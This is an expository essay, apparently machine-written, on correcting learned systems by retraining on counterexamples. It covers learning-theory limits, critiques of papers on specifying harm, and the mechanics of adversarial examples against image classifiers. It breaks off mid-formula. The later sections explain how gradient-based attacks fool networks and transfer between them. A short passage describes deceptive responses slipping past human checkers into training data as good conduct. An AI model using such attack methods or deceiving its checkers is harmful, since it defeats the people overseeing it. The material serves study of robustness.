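# Specifying what a learned system should not do: the limits of training on counterexamples

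## How a learned system is patched with counterexamples

Training on counterexamples is a way to correct a machine-learning system after someone has caught it doing the wrong thing. Engineers collect cases in which the system failed, attach the right answer to each, and retrain it with those cases in the data. Teams that build image classifiers, driving software and language models all do this to some degree. The method serves the same purpose as debugging in ordinary software, where a programmer can find the faulty line and rewrite it. A trained model has no such line because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set together during training, and engineers change those numbers mostly by changing the data.

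### From examples to behaviour

A model in this sense is a function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, engineers need examples, each an input x with a label y that gives the right answer, and a loss L, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the label and small when it is close. The training algorithm nudges the parameters, step by step, so as to lower the average loss over the n examples:

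(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The designers want to lower the expected loss over every input the system will ever receive. They cannot compute this without a list of those inputs, so they use the average loss over the examples instead. This works well as long as the examples and the cases in use come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of situation in the same proportions. The distribution behind the examples is called the training distribution, and correct behaviour on cases that were not in the training data is called generalisation. Modern networks generalise well to inputs that resemble their examples and badly to others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which cannot classify a fish as a fish. A network may also give no warning that it is failing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and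 colleagues, 2016) describes speech recognisers that are trained on clean recordings, do very poorly on noisy ones and still report high confidence.

Training a classifier produces a decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the answer switches from one class to another. Training examples constrain the boundary only in the regions they cover. Elsewhere, its shape depends on which shapes the model can form and which of those the training algorithm tends to produce. The distance from an example to the boundary is that example's margin.

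This procedure never gives the machine the objective itself, meaning what the designers want. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, separate three levels: the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the formula and data they actually use) and the revealed specification (what the system turns out to do). In image classification, the ideal is a model that classifies any image correctly, and the design is a model that misclassifies as few images as possible in a given labelled set. The ideal and the design can differ widely. Amazon, for example, trained a tool for rating job applicants on the résumés of people it had hired before. Those résumés were supposed to represent strong candidates but instead represented people like the company's past hires, and the tool marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

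A system's negative space is everything it could do that its designers would reject, including behavior no one has thought of. For a classifier, this is every input paired with every wrong answer. For a robot or software agent, it includes sequences of actions, which makes it much larger and harder to picture. A counterexample is one known member of the negative space.

### Four ways to exclude a behaviour

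Designers who know of a bad behaviour can write a rule, in ordinary code, that overrides the model whenever some condition holds. The rule leaves nothing to generalisation in the cases its condition covers, but it has no effect on other cases. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter with a hard-coded sequence that spins the propellers to gain altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground. They think this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Some commercial tasks are like this. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system for auditing delivery waybills that ran on 1,193 lines of rules, with a language model in reserve that made none of the decisions. Five or more similar errors trigger a revision, which typically changes one or two rules and is then checked against past cases. But a rule can still depend on generalisation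 if a trained model evaluates its condition, as when a vision model judges whether "the route is clear".

A penalty, by contrast, subtracts from the score each time the behaviour occurs during training. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who foresees this can penalise it, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every possible disruption, including damage to other vases, wall sockets and plaster. If the score has no term for the sockets, destroying them does not lower it. Even for the vase, the penalty applies only during training, so the robot's behaviour around a vase of another shape depends on what it learned from the ones it broke.

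A labelled counterexample supplies the right answer for one input. It carries more information than a penalty because it shows what the system should do instead, but behaviour on neighbouring inputs still depends on how the system generalises. Training on the counterexample does not guarantee that the system will get even that input right, because training lowers the average loss and can leave a single example wrong.

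A filter on outputs does not change the model, which still produces bad outputs; the filter blocks those it recognises. A list of banned strings blocks only those strings. A trained filter covers more, but it is a second classifier with its own training distribution and decision boundary, so it can fail in the same way as the model it filters. Developers often combine these methods; Rudner and Toner note that learned models frequently run alongside explicit rules. Of the four methods, only training on counterexamples relies mainly on generalisation, which is why people use it and also why it is hard to know how much a given patch has fixed.

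### The repair loop

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, describe a basic version of the loop for a network that detects cars in road images: generate images that the network gets wrong, add them to the training set, retrain, and repeat. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, took the same cycle from software engineering and had a language model propose tests for a person to check. For systems already in use, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, call it the reactive flywheel. The full loop has seven steps, and an assumption can fail at each one.

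Someone has to observe a failure before engineers can patch it. Failures reach engineers through logs, complaints, human operators who take over, or deliberate search, and the approach assumes that the important ones will turn up and that someone will recognise them. Chang and colleagues point out that the flywheel treats errors as finite and bound to emerge eventually. Dreossi and colleagues searched deliberately. Their detector scored about 98% on precision and recall on ordinary test images, but they still collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four search methods. In a separate run of repeated retraining, the first round of search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They read the growing search time as an informal measure of increasing assurance. That seems fair for the images their generator could draw, which had one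 to three cars from a stock of 36 models on one of 35 backgrounds, but it gives no assurance about scenes the generator could not draw, such as a road with a horse on it.

The next step is to describe the failure, on the assumption that the description identifies the cause. Dreossi and colleagues kept a table of the features of each misclassified image and looked for recurring combinations. In one analysis, they found that the detector missed white cars driving away on forest roads. That combination appeared 13 times in 500 counterexamples, so it is a useful lead but little more. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a large language model, describes a process that goes back to the training data. AI agents spot odd patterns in the model's answers, such as a leaked credential followed by a block of repeated text, and search the data for the defect that produced them. Humans set the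 priorities and approve the fix.

Once a failure is found, it must be labelled correctly. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates software through its screen. Each labelled failure includes the task, the screenshot, the action history, the wrong action, the error type, the corrected action and the annotator's reason. A wrong label can also make a correct output look like a failure. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), on a vision model, treats disagreement between the model and a label only as a reason to investigate, and leaves unresolved cases out of training.

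Training on one labelled case rarely changes a large model in a useful way, so engineers add variants of it. They assume that the variants cover all the inputs the correction should apply to and no others. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) defines the scope of an edit as all the inputs whose true answer the correction affects. If a language model needs a new answer to "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?", the scope includes rephrasings of that question and also the question of which country the person named in that answer governs. The hard cases are in-scope inputs that look unrelated to the correction and out-of-scope inputs that look related to it.

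A model can overcorrect when the variants it is trained on all fall on one side of the distinction it needs to learn. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and paired each with a control scene that had the same vehicle and no pedestrian. Trained on both, a driving model called ReCogDrive avoided collision in 75.1% of the critical moments tested. Trained without the control scenes, it avoided collision in 94.4%, but it had learned to brake at parked vehicles, and its forward progress when there was no pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224 on a scale where higher is better.

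Retraining carries the assumption that what already worked will go on working. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, doubt this on principle, which they put as "Changing Anything Changes Everything": a learned system mixes its signals together, so no improvement stays in its own compartment. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) supplies a measure. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is the share of such cases in a test set of N:

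NFR = (1/N) · (number of cases where the old answer = y and the new answer ≠ y)

Average accuracy can rise even when an update has a negative flip rate well above zero, meaning that the new model fails on cases the old one got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that flips are more likely when margins are small, because a slight shift in the decision boundary can then put a correctly classified case on the wrong side. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that maintains small language models. In one case, a model reached 99.3% accuracy after the first round of training, but further examples made it worse, and the system went back to the earlier version.

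The team then tests the new model, assuming that the test resembles actual use. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) retrained an image classifier on 600 images from 30 groups of known failures, then checked it on standard test sets and on 19 contrasting topics chosen to catch any new shortcut. The classifier improved on the known failures and got no worse on the other tests. Luo and colleagues first tested a model named AutoVLA by asking for its plan at fixed points along a route. On that test, training raised its collision-free rate from 26.1% to 57.9%. But when the model's own plans moved the simulated car, training raised its collision rate from 35.6% to 74.9%. Further training in which the model drove the simulated car lowered that rate to 12.3%.

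The last step is redeployment. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of robot learning, requires the new version to first beat the frozen old one on held-out cases, both at the site of the failure and elsewhere. This check still relies on conditions after release matching those of the test. Luo and colleagues ran ReCogDrive on a full-size car with a pedestrian dummy. The version that had done best in simulated driving passed safely in two of five trials, while an earlier version that had done much worse in simulation passed safely in four. This reversed their order in simulation, though five trials are few. Over a longer period, the system can also change its own surroundings. Sculley and colleagues observe that a live model often influences which data it will later learn from.

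### A worked example

A hypothetical pavement robot must stop for people and animals but may drive through litter. Its classifier receives the height h and speed s of whatever is ahead, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Five training examples (h, s), all of them people, have the label "stop": (6, 1), (6, 5), (7, 3), (8, 6) and (9, 2). Five more, all of them litter, have the label "go": (4, 1), (4, 5), (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 4). The training procedure finds the straight line that separates the two groups with the widest margin, which is h = 5. The robot stops for anything taller than that. This rule classifies all ten examples correctly, and every example is at least 1 unit from the line.

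The robot fails to stop for a running dog at (3, 9). The engineers label the case "stop", add it as an eleventh example and retrain. The widest-margin line is now 8h + 3s = 49, and the robot stops when the sum exceeds 49. It handles all eleven examples correctly. It responds to three objects that were never in the data as follows.

| Object ahead | (h, s) | 8h + 3s | Right answer | Before the patch | After the patch |
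|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running dog (the counterexample) | (3, 9) | 51 | stop | go | stop |
| Larger dog, running | (4, 8) | 56 | stop | go | stop |
| Cat, running | (1, 9) | 35 | stop | go | go |
| Person sitting still | (5.5, 0) | 44 | stop | stop | go |

The patch also corrects the larger dog, a similar error that nobody had listed, but it leaves the similar error with the cat. It also creates a new error with the sitting person. The line had to tilt to take in the dog, which moved its lower end towards the people, so an extra example of when to stop has made the robot drive on where it used to stop. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) lists three tests for a correction. The patch passes on reliability, because the corrected case is now right. It gets a mixed result on generalisation to related cases and fails on locality, which requires unrelated answers to stay the same.

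The only sign of this in the training data is that the smallest margin has dropped from 1 to about 0.23. The model makes no errors on that data before or after the patch.

The engineers could repeat the process with new counterexamples. Adding the sitting person works but reduces the smallest margin to about 0.05. Adding the cat fails because the piece of litter at (4, 5) lies inside the triangle formed by the cat and the two people at (6, 1) and (6, 5), so no straight line can separate the litter from all three. A more flexible model could use a curved boundary, but many different curves would fit the same points and classify unseen objects differently.

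### The question in precise form

Let N be the negative space, f₀ the original model, C a finite set of counterexamples and f_C the model after retraining with C. For any model f, let F(f) be the set of inputs on which f gives an answer in N. The engineers know that C is a subset of F(f₀). They want to know how large F(f_C) is, including both the old failures that remain, like the cat, and the new ones that retraining created, like the sitting person.

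How to measure the size of F(f_C) depends on who or what supplies the inputs. If inputs arrive as they do in ordinary use, the natural measure is the probability that the next one falls in F(f_C), perhaps weighted by the harm it would do, and a very rare failure counts for little. If someone deliberately picks inputs to make the model fail, as with adversarial examples, a failure's rarity offers no protection, and the measure is whether F(f_C) contains any input that this person can find. The question is then how much of the negative space the retrained model avoids under each measure, given a finite C.

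## When a list of exclusions can be completed and when it cannot

The negative space may be unbounded in several senses, each of which is a reason to doubt that a finite C can cover it. There may be too many inputs to list. There may be too many kinds of failure, so that the system learns nothing about some kinds from examples of others. Or new kinds may keep appearing, because the world changes or the system gains new options. The number of inputs is the weakest of these objections, even though it involves the largest figures.

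### A huge number of inputs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Each number has 256 possible values, so there are 256^150,528 possible images, or about 10^362,507. No training set will ever contain more than a tiny fraction of them, but it does not need to. The pavement robot's height and speed readings could take infinitely many values, and the rule "stop for anything taller than 5" still classified every possible pair.

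The number of examples a learner needs depends on how many rules it has to choose between. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes probably approximately correct learning, a criterion that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner receives correctly labeled cases drawn at random from a fixed source and must, with high probability, find a rule that is wrong on only a small share of the cases from that source. Let H be the set of candidate rules, ε the share of errors that the designers tolerate, and δ the probability they accept of exceeding that share.

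Take a bad rule, meaning one that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. The chance that it gets one random example right is below 1 − ε, and the chance that it gets m of them right is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives a sufficient number of examples:

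m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 2^20 candidate rules (about a million), ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,686 examples. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, and doubling the number of candidate rules adds only about 69 examples.

The guarantee holds only if the right rule is among the candidates and the cases in use come from the same source as the examples. Even then, the designers have accepted errors on 1% of cases, and a rule could fail on every wheelchair user and still stay well under that limit.

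Engineers who go looking for failures also break the condition about the source, because their counterexamples are not a random sample. In a method from Angluin's paper, they can still repair the model with these counterexamples, then test each new version on fresh random cases and stop when a version passes them all. Version i has to pass (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)/ε cases. At the same settings as before, that is 369 for the first version and 993 for the tenth. The number rises because each new version is another chance for a bad model to pass by luck.

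The formula gives a much larger number for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so about 2.2 billion examples would be sufficient. Networks often generalise from many fewer, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many they need. A huge input space prevents learning only in the extreme case where nothing connects one input to another. If every possible way of labelling the images counts as a candidate rule, for example, ln|H| is about 0.69 times the number of images, and an example carries no information about any image except itself.

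### What a negative example adds

Suppose a warehouse robot has a load limit of some whole number of kilograms, or no limit, and a program must learn the limit, if any, from examples of permitted loads. If the program always guesses the heaviest load so far and there is no limit, it will keep revising its guess forever. If the program instead settles on "no limit" when the limit is 40, no permitted load will reveal the mistake. One example of a forbidden 41-kilogram load solves the problem, because it rules out "no limit" and leaves at most 40 possible limits.

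This is a small instance of a theorem about learning a language from its sentences, which E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives the general form. Take an infinite series of languages, each containing all of the previous one and more, plus one language made up of exactly the sentences in the whole series. No learner can learn every language in such a collection from correct sentences alone. The proof constructs a sequence of sentences to defeat any given learner. The sequence starts with sentences of the smallest language until the learner settles on that language, then adds sentences of the next, and so on. The learner either changes its guess infinitely often or eventually sticks to a guess that is wrong for a language the sentences fit.

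The obstacle disappears when the learner also sees negative examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives Gold's argument for collections that contain all the finite languages and an infinite one. The learner guesses the infinite language until a negative example refutes it, after which only finite languages remain. A negative example can therefore supply information that no number of positive examples contains, which is the best theoretical reason for collecting counterexamples.

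The difficulty in Gold's theorem comes from candidate languages that contain one another. People often take the theorem to show that complicated languages are hard to learn, which is one of the misreadings Johnson discusses. A learner with only one candidate has nothing to learn, however complicated that candidate is. An infinite collection of languages with no sentence in common is also easy, because the first sentence identifies the language. By the same reasoning, an intricate prohibition can be easy to learn if the learner has no close alternatives to confuse it with.

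Gold's standard of success is also weaker than an engineer would like, because the learner only has to reach the right rule eventually and then keep it. There is no time limit, and the learner need not be able to detect that it has found the right rule. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the framework to programs that try to detect a language model's false statements. It shows that detection is as hard as Gold's original problem if the program learns only from true statements, but always possible if it also learns from false ones and all the statements are labelled. However, the proof relies on a list that eventually includes every possible statement with the right label, which nobody could supply. The proof therefore shows that labelled errors contain the missing information, but not how many of them a learner needs.

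### How many counterexamples are enough

Angluin quantified this using a model in which a learner proposes a complete rule and a teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. Learning theorists call such a proposal an equivalence query. The model is an idealised repair loop in which the teacher always finds a failure if one exists. In some versions the learner can also make membership queries, in which it picks a case and requests its label, much as an engineer might ask an annotator about a variant of a known failure.

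Angluin's best-known result, from 1987, concerns finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. If the smallest automaton for the target rule has n states, her algorithm, L*, needs at most n proposals. The last proposal is correct, so the learner sees at most n − 1 counterexamples.

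The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* contain a short proof that L* needs only a limited number of counterexamples. L* keeps a list of strings that it has established lead to different states. When it receives a counterexample, it uses membership queries to find a letter at which its proposed automaton goes wrong, which reveals a state missing from the list. The list cannot grow beyond n, the number of states in the smallest correct automaton. In the notes' example, the rule is to accept a string of a's and b's if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The smallest automaton for this rule has four states, and L* learns it from two counterexamples, both the string bbb. It then gives the right answer for infinitely many strings.

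Membership queries are essential to this speed. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proved that no algorithm can learn automata exactly from equivalence queries alone in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. For a suitably chosen family of automata, any guess of reasonable size has a counterexample that eliminates very few of the remaining candidates, so an unhelpful teacher can keep correcting the learner while revealing almost nothing. The result does not rule out learning automata approximately from random examples, but it does mean that a long log of failures may contain very little information, and that labels for cases the engineers choose can be more useful.

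Some prohibitions have no pattern for L* or any other method to find. Suppose that exactly one string of n bits is forbidden, and that every guess must name one string. Each wrong guess eliminates only the string it names, and Angluin shows that the learner may need 2^n − 1 guesses. For n = 20, that is 1,048,575. The 1,686 random examples were enough for the same number of candidate rules, 2^20, because the learned rule only had to be right on 99% of cases. Such a rule can miss the forbidden string if that string seldom comes up.

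One counterexample is enough if the learner may also guess that nothing is forbidden, because the only possible counterexample to that guess is the forbidden string itself, as Angluin notes in the 1990 paper. More generally, a learner that is free to propose any rule can follow the majority of the remaining candidates on every case. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of them, so log₂ N counterexamples are enough for N candidates. If any set of strings might be forbidden, there are 2^(2^n) candidates, and this bound rises to 2^n. Each counterexample settles only one string, so in the worst case any method has to get every string wrong once.

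Real prohibitions usually have more structure than this, and Angluin's 1988 paper includes a class that is a list of exclusions. Each case has n yes-or-no features, and each exclusion bars some combination of at most k of them. The cars that Dreossi and colleagues' detector missed fit a combination of three features (white, driving away, on a forest road). The algorithm starts by barring every combination of up to k features, and therefore bars everything. When it learns that it has blocked a permitted case, it drops every exclusion that covers that case. It needs at most (2n + 1)^k counterexamples and never allows anything it should block, but it blocks so many permitted cases early on that a pavement robot that learned this way would hardly move at first.

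The table compares these results for n = 20, with combinations of up to three features and an automaton of 20 states.

| What may be forbidden | What the learner may do | Number sufficient in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever one of 2^20 candidate rules forbids | See random labelled cases, and err on 1% of them | 1,686 examples (with 95% confidence) |
| One string | Guess one string at a time | 1,048,575 guesses |
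| One string | Also guess that nothing is forbidden | 1 counterexample |
| Any set of strings | Guess any set | 1,048,576 counterexamples |
| Combinations of up to three features | Guess lists of such combinations | 68,921 counterexamples |
| Whatever an automaton rejects | Guess automata and ask for labels | 19 counterexamples |

Having many kinds of failure prevents a list of exclusions from being completed only if the kinds have nothing in common that the learner can represent. Someone has to supply that common structure by choosing the features or the type of rule. If they choose badly, the right rule may not be among the candidates.

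The numbers in the table do not cover new kinds of failure, because they hold only if the right answers stay the same. If the right answers change after the learner has finished, the count starts again. The system may cause the change itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) mentions recommendation systems, whose suggestions alter how their users behave. A more capable system can also reach options that did not exist when the designers drew up the list.

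### Whether anyone can specify harm completely

The theorems also assume a teacher who knows the right answer to every case. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can contain all of that knowledge when the thing to avoid is harm. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true division of cases into harmful and harmless, and S the specification. The entropy H(O) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about whether a case is harmful. The mutual information I(O; S) is the number of those bits that the specification supplies. Young's theorem is that, for any O that is external to the specification,

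I(O; S) < H(O)

which would mean that some uncertainty always remains. The proof is a sketch. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine O completely, which contradicts this.

The proof fails at its first step, which assumes the conclusion. A thing can be copied completely even if the copy is external to it. A written note of a fair coin toss carries the full one bit of entropy, although the note is not part of the coin. A car's software can likewise hold the rule "no more than 30 km/h on this street" and sort every speed exactly as the law does, although the law is external to the software. A specification of harm needs only one fact about each case, whether it is harmful. It does not have to contain everything in its territory, which is impossible for the map Young compares it to.

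A standard identity shows what is really at stake:

I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S)

The last term, H(O | S), is the uncertainty left about a case after someone applies the specification to it. It is zero if the specification never treats a harmful case and a harmless one alike, which one has to check separately for each prohibition. Young imagines medical cases with 0.8 bits of entropy, of which a system captures 0.4. This example illustrates how one might measure a gap but doesn't show that a gap must exist.

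The paper's informal examples are better than its theorem. Chemotherapy may be harmful to a patient in palliative care and beneficial to one whom doctors hope to cure. A specification that mentions only the drug has a gap, and adding the aim of the treatment closes it. Medical triage is harder, because if doctors can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, people may know all the facts and still disagree about which choice does less harm. Young measures such disagreement by "semantic entropy", the entropy of the distribution of meanings people give a word. If half of people hold one view of harm and half hold another, the entropy is one bit.

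Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth about a concept whose semantic entropy is above zero. The supporting argument relies on the flawed theorem, but disagreement about the concept is still an obstacle, because it leaves no single O for the specification to match. Designers can pick one reading, perhaps because a law or a vote requires it, and write a specification that is complete for that reading, but people who hold the other view will keep finding counterexamples. Young also points out that categories of harm grow over time, as when people add emotional harm to rules for robots that had covered only injuries. This is another case of the problem of new kinds, which no amount of precision at the start can prevent.

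### The case that prohibitions are finite

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, takes the opposite view, at least of prohibitions. The paper offers an explanation for other people's finding that language models trained only on their mistakes often do as well as models trained on preferences, and it reports no new experiments. In one case Cheng cites, a method that penalises wrong reasoning and never rewards correct reasoning matched two standard methods on mathematics tests.

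Developers usually ask human raters which of two responses is better. The answer depends on who the user is, what they already know, and how qualities such as accuracy, tone and brevity trade off against one another. The right balance for each quality depends on the others, so no finite set of comparisons fully determines the preference. Models therefore learn surface signs of a good response, such as agreement with the user, and Cheng thinks that more data of the same kind cannot fix this.

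Cheng considers "what is wrong with this response?" an easier question. He argues that a fault such as a false statement or a self-contradiction is either present or absent, does not depend on other faults or on context, and can be checked without knowing everything people want. Designers can therefore list prohibitions, and each new one can only shrink the set of permitted responses. In his view, after enough prohibitions nearly any remaining response will be acceptable, because the model's earlier training on ordinary text already makes sensible responses likely. Cheng also cites Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirming cases proves it. He concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may resist negative specification, and proposes leaving these to preference training.

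Much of this argument is sound. It is easier to tell that a sum is wrong than to tell which of two essays is better, and learning from errors alone should work best in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Many prohibitions are also short. But the argument that the list converges has a gap, because a region can keep shrinking without ever becoming small. Removing 1, 2, 3 and so on from the whole numbers, one at a time, always leaves infinitely many. Angluin's forbidden strings are discrete, independent, checkable and stable, so they meet all of Cheng's conditions. Yet if any set of strings may be forbidden, a learner may need over a million counterexamples for strings of only 20 bits. Independence, which Cheng counts as an advantage, makes learning as slow as possible here, because one failure gives the learner no information about another.

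Popper's asymmetry also applies to claims about what a system never does. "This system never gives out private data" is a general claim, so one leak refutes it, but no number of safe answers proves it.

A list of exclusions may also go out of date, since a correct statement about who is prime minister can become false after an election. Prohibitions that are compatible on paper can also conflict when a system has to act. A language model can usually refuse to answer, but a car at speed has no equivalent option, and braking, swerving and carrying on may each break some rule.

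### From a complete list to a trained model

Suppose that the designers do have a complete and correct list. They still have to train a model to follow it, and Maier and colleagues argue that training does not guarantee this. They call the contrary belief the objective satisfaction assumption. Let f̂ be the model that training produces, f* the best possible function of any kind, and L now the average loss over all the cases that the model will meet in use. The shortfall splits into three parts:

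L(f̂) − L(f*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because training stops before reaching the best settings for the data. Estimation error arises because the data are a finite and often biased sample of real cases. Approximation error arises because the model may be unable to represent the best function. Maier and colleagues hold that all three are above zero in practice, so the model almost surely misses its objective even if the objective is perfect. They add that "misclassified images must exist" in computer vision. Optimisation error can be negative, because a model whose training stops early sometimes does better on real cases than the model that fits the data best. Their conclusion still holds, because the three errors always add up to at least the approximation error.

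That last inference is too strong. A loss usually measures confidence as well as correctness, so a classifier that gave the right class a probability of 99% on every image would still have some loss even though it made no mistakes. L* also shows that a learner can learn the exact rule when the class of rules is small and the teacher is perfect. For large networks, though, the conclusion is very likely true, mainly because of estimation error. Many more functions fit any finite set of examples than are correct everywhere, and training may favour one that relies on a coincidence in those examples. Maier and colleagues mention vision models that learn to associate foliage with insects and then fail when an insect appears against a different background.

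This also limits Cheng's claim that a new prohibition never reopens an old region. The claim holds for a written list, where entries only accumulate, but not for a model retrained on examples of the list. Adding an extra case of "stop" to the pavement robot's training made it drive on towards a sitting person.

### Two prohibitions

"Do not hit a pedestrian" is nearly as good an example for Cheng as a speed limit. One could write it as "the vehicle must not touch a person who is outside a vehicle", and investigators can usually establish afterwards whether contact occurred. A regulator could decide each borderline case, such as someone pushing a bicycle or a worker halfway down from a lorry, in a sentence. Young asks whether a car does harm if it protects a pedestrian by endangering its passengers. That is a conflict between two prohibitions, and it doesn't make it less clear what counts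 as hitting someone.

The difficulty is in recognizing a person. The car has to act before contact, using camera images and other sensor readings. The written rule does not describe what a person looks like when half hidden by a van, lying in the road or dressed as a bear for a carnival, so the system has to learn this from examples. The number of possible images does not itself prevent this, because people share many features that a network can represent. But the examples never guarantee that the network has learned the right features, and new sights keep appearing in towns, as electric scooters did. Designers also cannot forbid everything and then loosen the restrictions. The driving model that learned to brake at every parked vehicle avoided more collisions but lost most of its forward progress.

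"Do not deceive" can be defined just as briefly, as "do not try to make someone believe what you take to be false", but the words of a response do not settle whether it breaks the rule. Suppose a stranger at a station tells a traveller that the last train has gone. If the stranger has misread the timetable, the statement is false but honest. The statement may well be deceptive even if it is true, for example if the stranger drives a taxi and a free bus is waiting round the corner. A check for factual errors, one of Cheng's examples of a clear prohibition, would flag the honest mistake and miss the deception.

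In Young's terms, a specification based only on the text leaves H(O | S) above zero. Adding what the speaker believes and intends would remove much of this uncertainty, but designers have no reliable way to determine either for a language model. Even then, people would disagree about whether flattery, tactful omission or a bluff in a negotiation counts as deceit, so a developer has to choose an interpretation before anyone can label the data.

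Deception also makes the teacher's labels unreliable, and Gold's and Angluin's results require correct labels. People usually notice a collision with a pedestrian, but a checker who is deceived by a response labels it "acceptable". The response never enters the set of counterexamples, and if it enters the training data at all, it is as an example of good conduct.

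## How adversarial examples are made and used for training

Images are much easier to label than examples of deception, because people can usually see what a picture shows. Engineers can also generate image counterexamples automatically, in any quantity. The most thoroughly studied counterexamples are therefore pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered that small changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. For pictures that a network classified correctly, they had a program search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The search succeeded on every picture they tried, and the changes were hard to see. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled a whole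 set of altered photographs "ostrich".

Random changes are much less harmful than targeted ones. In one comparison on handwritten digits, about half the digits were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but none were after targeted changes about a sixteenth as large. Adversarial examples made for one digit network also fooled a second, smaller one 20.3% of the time, while random noise of greater size never did. An attacker may therefore succeed without access to the network under attack.

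Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on the altered pictures with their correct labels. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and constantly replaced some of the pool with new ones. A small digit network trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without the pool. But each new example required a slow search, which made the method impractical for larger networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation of why adversarial examples exist and used it to develop a much faster way to make them.

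### Why small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose that it has 1,000 weights, each 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker may shift every input by 0.1. The worst choice is to raise the inputs with positive weights and lower the others, or the reverse. Every shift then pushes the score the same way, and the total change is

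1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

If the model converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, a change of 1 in the score can raise the probability from 38% to 62% and reverse the decision. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically change the score by only about 0.03. In general, the worst-case change is the size of the shift in each input times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. A picture has thousands of inputs, so a tiny shift in each can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%.

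The same arithmetic applies to the pavement robot. After its patch, it stops when 8h + 3s exceeds 49, and a person with h = 6 and s = 1 scores 51. Lowering both readings by 0.2 reduces the score to 48.8, so the robot drives on.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks are close enough to linear around any given picture for this explanation to cover them too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks that consist of many linear pieces joined together. A picture and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and there were more joins in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The explanation therefore holds for linear models but is at best a rough approximation for deep ones, although an attack based on it can still work if the approximation gives the right direction.

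Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a more recent explanation. They adjusted random noise until a network assigned more than 90% probability to a class, such as "cat", then estimated how many independent directions such images vary in. For small pictures made of 3,072 numbers, the estimate was about 3,060, compared with about 20 for real photographs of any one class. If the region of images that the network classifies as cats extends in nearly every direction, a picture of a dog is likely to be close to some part of it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions resisted attack better, but even the most robust networks classified vastly more images as members of a class than people would. This evidence is a correlation, and the number of dimensions alone does not determine how close a picture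 is to the region, since a tiny ball also extends in all 3,072 directions.

### The one-step attack and the repeated attack

Both standard attacks use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training uses the same calculation, but as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explains in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, while an attack adjusts the input to raise it. Anyone who can train a network this way can therefore also attack it.

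Goodfellow and colleagues' method takes a single step. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, x for the picture, y for its correct label and ε for the largest change allowed to any pixel. The altered picture is
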